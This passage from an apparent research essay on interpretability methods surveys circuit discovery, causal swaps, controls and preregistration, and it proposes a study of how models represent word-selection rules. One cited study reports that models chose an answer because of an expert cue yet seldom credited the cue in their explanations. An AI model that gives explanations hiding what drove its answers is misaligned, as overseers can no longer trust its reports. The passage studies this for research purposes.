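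In these six models, their method found circuits that differed in both their connections and what they did. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, which makes its negative result for common and rare words more credible. However, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair are very different operations, so the check doesn't establish that the method could detect a subtler difference, such as the one between a shared procedure with a position variable and two similar procedures for "first" and "last".

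Training a model on a known rule also doesn't guarantee a known mechanism, as the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza showed, which is why the direct tests on the six models were necessary. An engineer can avoid this uncertainty by compiling a program into a network, which means setting the weights so that particular neurons carry out particular steps. Geiger and colleagues did this by hand for their small network that compares inputs.

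A method that succeeds on such a network may still fail on a trained one. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a network trained on the matching-pairs task had no groups of neurons that worked as the algorithm's variables. The researchers found the variables only after they rotated the activations to look along new directions that combined several neurons. A compiled network that keeps each variable in its own neurons would not test whether a method can find such directions.

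Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs had the best average performance at finding circuits across the tasks in MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods. EAP-IG methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keep the highest-ranked ones. Yet in the copying task, with circuits of the same size, EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of Pythia models with more than 160 million weights, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99%. The researchers attribute this to EAP-IG ranking each connection separately, so the ones it keeps may not link up into a working circuit.

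The method with the best average on a benchmark can therefore do poorly on a particular task, so a good average doesn't show that a method will work for stated rules. Even ACDC, which did far better here, returned different circuits when the researchers ran it again on the same task.

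## A study that could separate the rival accounts

Researchers have tested the four accounts with different rules, models and methods, so the results are often hard to compare. A better test would run every experiment on the same rules and compare the results with predictions written down beforehand. The study proposed below would do this with existing methods. All results given for the running example are hypothetical.

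### Rules, prompts and models

Each rule in the proposed set has two parts, so that the study can test whether a model keeps them separate. The first part determines which word the model picks from a list: the first, second, second-to-last, last, longest, shortest, alphabetically earliest or alphabetically latest. The second determines how the model writes that word: unchanged, in capitals, in quotation marks, twice, or as its first letter only. Combining the eight ways of picking a word with the five ways of writing it gives 40 rules.

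The researchers would reserve ten of these combinations for the final test and make sure that each part also appears in other rules. For example, they could reserve "the last word in capitals" but work with "the last word, twice" and "the first word in capitals".

Every rule would come in five versions:

| Version | Example | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Answer with the first word in capitals" | – |
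| Paraphrase | "Give the opening word in upper case" | The rule from its usual wording |
| Mention only | "The password is 'first'. Answer with the last word in capitals" | Using a word from merely containing it |
| Opposite | "Answer with the last word in capitals", with the same list | Following the rule from giving a habitual answer |
| Unfamiliar symbols | "'Blick' means first and 'dax' means last. Answer with the dax word in capitals" | The meaning of a word from its associations |

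The meanings of the invented words would change from prompt to prompt, so a trace of the word "dax" alone wouldn't be enough to determine which end of the list to use. The lists would also vary in length, so the last item wouldn't always be the third.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* gives a model the same input under a normal instruction and a conflicting one, and scores both answers against the normal answer. A model that still gives the normal answer under the conflicting instruction has ignored that instruction. The proposed study could likewise check whether each wrong answer is the one the opposite rule would give, to see whether the model tends to fall back on one end of the list.

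In most prompts the rule would come before the list, so that the activation at the end of the rule can't contain the answer. In a smaller set the list would come first, because Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a swap could work with one order and fail with the other.

OLMo 2 would be a good first model because its checkpoints and training data are public. The researchers would repeat the study on a second model family with base and tuned versions, such as Qwen or Llama.

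Researchers would first check that the model can follow each rule before looking inside it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues reason that a model that can't do a task may have no representation of the instruction, or one unlike that of a more capable model. Most of their models gave an allowed kind of answer more than half the time, but that standard is too lenient for this study because a model that always capitalised the wrong word would meet it. Requiring correct answers on 80% of prompts would be safer, although the conclusions would then apply only to rules the model follows well.

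### What each account predicts

The table lists the experiments in the order the researchers would run them. For the swaps, the donor prompt has the rule "answer with the first word" and the list "lamp, river, coat". The recipient prompt has the rule "answer with the last word in capitals" and the list "stone, apple, kite", so its normal answer is "KITE".

Each column lists the predictions that would follow if one account were the complete explanation. The compact-digest column covers only an opaque digest, because the variable-binding predictions would apply to a digest with separable parts.

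| Experiment | Surface cues | Separate skills | Compact digest | Variable binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paraphrases, invented words and new combinations | Accuracy falls as the wording becomes less familiar | Accuracy is high for familiar rules and low for unfamiliar combinations | Accuracy is high wherever the model can form a digest | Accuracy is high even for new combinations of familiar parts |
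| 2. Probe for "first" or "last", tested on mention-only prompts and new combinations | It follows the words present | It works only for rules used to train it | It works for those rules but not reliably for new combinations | It works for new combinations |
| 3. Swap of the whole state at the end of the rule | "KITE", or an answer that depends on the donor's wording | "stone", if the trigger is there | "stone" | "stone", if both parts are there |
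| 4. Later tokens can read only the end of the rule | Accuracy falls | Either result is possible | Accuracy stays high | Either result is possible |
| 5. Swap of the position alone, in a reserved combination | No reliable change | "KITE" or "stone" | "KITE" or "stone" | "STONE" |
| 6. Direction found with one rule, tried on others | It works for rules with the same words | It rarely works for other rules | It works no better for rules that share a part | It works for rules that share the part |
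| 7. Disabling components found with one rule | Prompts with the same words suffer | Mainly that rule suffers | Many rules suffer if the components write or read the digest | Rules that share the part suffer |
| 8. Errors on new inputs | They depend on the wording | They cluster in particular rules | The model follows a different whole rule | One part is wrong and the other right |

In experiment 4, the researchers would stop the tokens in the list and the answer from attending to any token of the rule except the last. They would also do the reverse and block attention only to that last token.

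Experiments 1 to 3 mostly test the surface-cue account, because the other three accounts make similar predictions. Experiments 5 and 6 best separate those three from one another.

### Results that would refute an account

The surface-cue account would fail as a complete explanation if donors that use "dax" changed the answer in line with the rule as often as donors that use "last", and if mention-only donors changed it to match the rule and not the word in the password. An association with a particular word could not produce both results.

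To refute the separate-skills account, the researchers would have to show that a part found in some rules works in others. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues ran a similar test on languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). In one language, they found a direction that controlled a grammatical choice, such as a singular or plural verb. They then swapped values along the same direction in other languages. Across 15 languages and four models, the swaps worked better than controls that used unrelated words as labels or a different grammatical construction. The swaps also worked better between languages with similar syntax.

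This design could use rules instead of languages. A direction that separates "first" from "last" when the answer is in capitals might also separate them when the answer is in quotation marks. Testing paraphrased rules would show whether this transfer depends on the part the rules share or the words they share.

Partial sharing could make the result hard to judge. *Weight Patching* found that six instruction-following tasks had a similar overall organisation, but their most important heads and neurons overlapped little. Restoring neurons found with one task usually helped that task most. Supporters of separate skills and of a shared format could both cite a result like this, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how much transfer counts as sharing.

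The compact-digest account predicts that a digest at the rule's last token is enough for the model to follow the rule. If accuracy collapsed in experiment 4, that digest would not be sufficient. If blocking only the last token made no difference, the digest would not be necessary either. The model might instead form its digest over several tokens, so the researchers should say in advance which tokens they will test.

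A behavioural result could count strongly against variable binding. Suppose a model reliably gave the last word in quotation marks and the first word in capitals but could not give the last word in capitals. A general operation with separate variables should handle that combination, so the failure would suggest the model had learned particular rules. A failed position swap would be weaker evidence, because the model might represent the position elsewhere or in a form the search can't find.

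### Testing whether an effect is specific to the position

Even if a swap produced "STONE", the researchers would need to show that information about the position caused it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for such claims and tests it on a different question, which is whether a model explaining an answer uses the information that caused the answer.

Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4% of cases. The models might still have used the cue internally while writing the explanations, so Eftekharizadeh tried three ways to detect this.

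One method was to rank components by how much they affected the explanation. A few seemed to matter most, but when Eftekharizadeh tested them on other questions, they did not stand out clearly enough from random components. Another method was to patch activations from the answering run into the explaining run, which moved the model's next-word prediction by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the expert had named.

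The main test looked for directions that encode which option the expert named. In Llama 3.2 3B, these directions recovered that information very accurately (R² = 0.95). Removing them had a small but measurable effect, about 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh compared this with two controls:

- The covariance-matched control uses a random direction drawn so that it reflects how the model's activations normally vary.
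- The shuffled-label control scrambles the options' labels in the training data and then fits a direction by the same procedure.

The real directions had a larger effect than the covariance-matched ones, so with that control alone they would have looked specific to the cue. But the shuffled-label directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, although they no longer encoded the correct options. Before the final test, Eftekharizadeh had set a limit on the ratio

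R = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the real direction|.

The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R had to be below 0.5, and the result failed.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard in one of its two interventions, but that intervention changed the activations about three times as much along the real direction as along the shuffled-label one, and about twelve times as much as along the covariance-matched one. The edits differed in size even though every direction had the same length, because the size of an edit depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports the pass but doesn't treat it as clear evidence of use.

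The models may have used the cue despite the negative results. Eftekharizadeh tested layers where the cue was easiest to decode, which tend to be early and close to the cue's words, and acknowledges that the models might use the information elsewhere. A failed test therefore counts as "not established" for the tested intervention under the standard.

The researchers would scramble the labels for the position and repeat the entire search. Suppose swaps along the real direction raised the rate of "STONE" from 5% to 65%, and swaps along the shuffled-label direction raised it from 5% to 40%. R would be 35/60, or about 0.58, so the effect would not be specific enough even before allowing for uncertainty. The researchers would also report the size of every edit. To avoid favouring early layers, they could choose one early, one middle and one late layer before seeing any results.

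### Stating what the causal claim assumes

A control can only address an alternative that someone has thought of. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) therefore ask authors to publish the conditions under which their results would support a causal claim. Economists call these identification assumptions. One such assumption for activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and a large effect can't rule out that it did.

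Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions. Six papers discussed some of them, and four stated none. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. Three others, including the study of Alpaca by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, did so in part.

They then had two coders classify 30 papers. None appeared to have a section dedicated to assumptions, and 19 to 26 replaced assumptions with a performance measure, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. This larger audit is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so finding none is little evidence about the full papers. The coders also agreed only modestly on whether a paper had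 disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The ten-paper audit covered the main texts, but only one person coded it and the sample wasn't random.

The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test or challenge each core assumption, and explain what follows if one fails. The proposed study could begin with these three:

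| Assumption | How to test it | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The swap works through a route the model normally uses | Compare the altered activations with ordinary ones, and check that removing the position information stops the model from following the rule | The state can control the answer, but the model may not normally use it |
| The search finds a variable in the model and doesn't create one | Repeat the search in a model with random weights, and test the reserved combinations | The search can produce the predicted answers, but the model may not have the proposed parts |
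| The score reflects the complete rule | Score the whole written answer as well as its first token | The result applies only to the start of the answer |

### Sampling rules as well as prompts

A study that tests many lists with only a few rules can look larger than it is. If a model handles one rule unusually well, most prompts with that rule will give similar results. The design effect estimates how much information this similarity costs:

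design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items for each rule and ρ is the correlation between results for the same rule. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide about the same information.

With four rules, 50 items per rule and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 200 items count as about 13 independent items. With 40 rules and five items per rule, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 200 items count as about 91.

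Writing more lists for the same four rules would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of lists, the effective number would not rise above 4/0.3, or about 13.3. The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, so the researchers would need a pilot study to estimate the real one.

The 40 rules aren't completely independent either, because eight of them use capitals and five select the last word. A mixed-effects model can account for such groups. Boguraev and colleagues used one to account for differences between models, between the languages in which they found directions, and between the languages in which they tested them. The proposed analysis would do the same for models, ways of selecting a word, and ways of giving it.

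### Fixing the analysis and thresholds in advance

Researchers also have many reasonable ways to analyse the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in how to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right person's name, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and main location.

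Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common located it in late layers. The choice of evaluation metric had the most influence, but keeping it fixed only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from comparing small circuits with large ones. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only their main location, 27% of the pairs disagreed. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits contained some information. The 27% figure is a fairer measure of disagreement about location, but it is still high and comes from one model and one task.

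A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have reported either early or late layers. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the relevant data, prevents this but doesn't make the chosen analysis correct. The proposed study should therefore register one main analysis and a few reasonable alternatives, then report whether any alternative would have changed the conclusion.

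The researchers would also register thresholds. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim after it misses a threshold they fixed in advance. McCann set four thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer. When tested on the model it came from, the explanation was bound to pass three of them, because the predictions were equivalent to the measurements or the model was compared with itself. It failed the fourth, which concerned the model's outputs, with an error 1.74 times the limit. A threshold fixed in advance is therefore useful only if the result could fail to meet it.

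*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) uses a threshold to judge predictions. A prediction is corroborated if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold and falsified if the whole interval lies below it. The paper applied this rule to a prediction about the model Gemma and reported the opposite of what was predicted.

The proposed study might set the threshold for a successful position swap at 65%. Suppose swaps succeeded in 80% of 200 cases. With four rules, the approximate 95% interval would run from 58% to 100%, which includes the threshold, so the result would be inconclusive. With 40 rules, the interval would run from 72% to 88%, entirely above the threshold, which would corroborate the prediction.

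*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) keeps a public list of its predictions and marks each as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a check on the measurement or intervention fails, and it can't later be changed to a pass. The paper also leaves three training runs unexamined so that they can be used in a later replication. The reserved rule combinations would serve a similar purpose, provided the researchers analysed them only once. In Eftekharizadeh's study, an effect in Llama 3.2 1B appeared while the design could still be changed, then disappeared in the final test.

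### Predicting answers to new inputs

An explanation can fit every tested prompt because two possible variables always changed together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron involved in choosing the masculine form in a translation. If every doctor in the data were a man and every man a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only sentences about female doctors, or about men who aren't doctors, could show which it represents.

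Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's internal variables helps predict when it will be wrong. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and five tasks, including the price comparisons that Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca. Their most successful method was counterfactual simulation. They took the state that supposedly holds a variable in a new prompt and inserted it into several prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the outputs matched what the hypothesised algorithm would produce, they predicted that the model would also answer the new prompt correctly.

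In one test, changing the currency in the price task lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence, best version | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe predicted errors best on familiar prompts but was much less useful after the change. Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes and improved AUROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods.

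Counterfactual simulation had a smaller advantage where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. In the study's only instruction-following task, it scored 0.77 on reworded prompts, against 0.74 for the model's confidence, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Swapping some early states also had strong effects even though those states predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not its final answer was right.

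For a stricter test, the researchers could predict which wrong answer the model will give. Suppose a new prompt says "first", but the internal state they identified as representing the position has the value "last". For the list "stone, apple, kite", they would predict "kite" before looking at the output. They would test such predictions on longer lists, different separators and words from other languages. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those based on the model's confidence, on an ordinary probe, or on a classifier that sees only the prompt's wording.

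### Comparing one model with another

The researchers also have to decide what would count as the same mechanism in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components may be similar: they may do the same job, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or have similar weights or activations. Only the first is essential for saying that two circuits do the same thing.

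Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size. These heads usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Their development was very similar between runs of the same size (average correlation 0.99), but their locations varied more. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't show that they all had the same effect on the output.

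McCann found a similar problem with directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia run failed to reconstruct the activations of another, but rotating those activations to match the first run almost completely restored the reconstruction. Two models can therefore encode the same information along different directions. McCann reports such rotations even between checkpoints of one training run.

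For these reasons, the researchers shouldn't expect to find the position in the same layer, head or direction in OLMo 2 and Qwen. They would repeat the search in each model and test whether the position swap still produces "STONE". For the base and tuned versions, they would first check whether a direction from one works in the other without adjustment, then repeat the search and the swap in each.

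Repeating the study across training runs would be harder. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as options for this kind of research, but the Pythia runs in Trott's study have at most 410 million weights and may be too small to follow many of the 40 rules. Researchers could instead tune one OLMo 2 base model several times with different random seeds. This would show how much the results depend on chance in tuning, but not how much they depend on the first stage of training.

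### Questions the study would leave open

A successful position swap would show that a model can change the position without changing the answer's format. The model might still have separate routines for capitals and quotation marks that both read the same position variable. Researchers would need to trace the components after that variable to find out whether the routines share an operation.

An opaque digest would be a reasonable explanation if every position swap failed, but swaps of the whole rule worked and the model followed the reserved combinations. However, a position variable that the search had missed could give the same results.

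The rules are also unusually easy to score. An instruction such as "be polite" has no single correct answer and allows many degrees of compliance, so a result for word lists wouldn't automatically apply to it. The researchers could add exceptions to the 40 rules, such as "give the last word unless it names an animal", which would require the model to represent a condition as well.

The study would need a different design for models that write out their reasoning. Such a model might copy the rule into its written reasoning and reread it before every step, so a swap at the end of the original instruction could fail even if the model used the same variables throughout. The researchers would have to repeat the swap wherever the model restated the rule.
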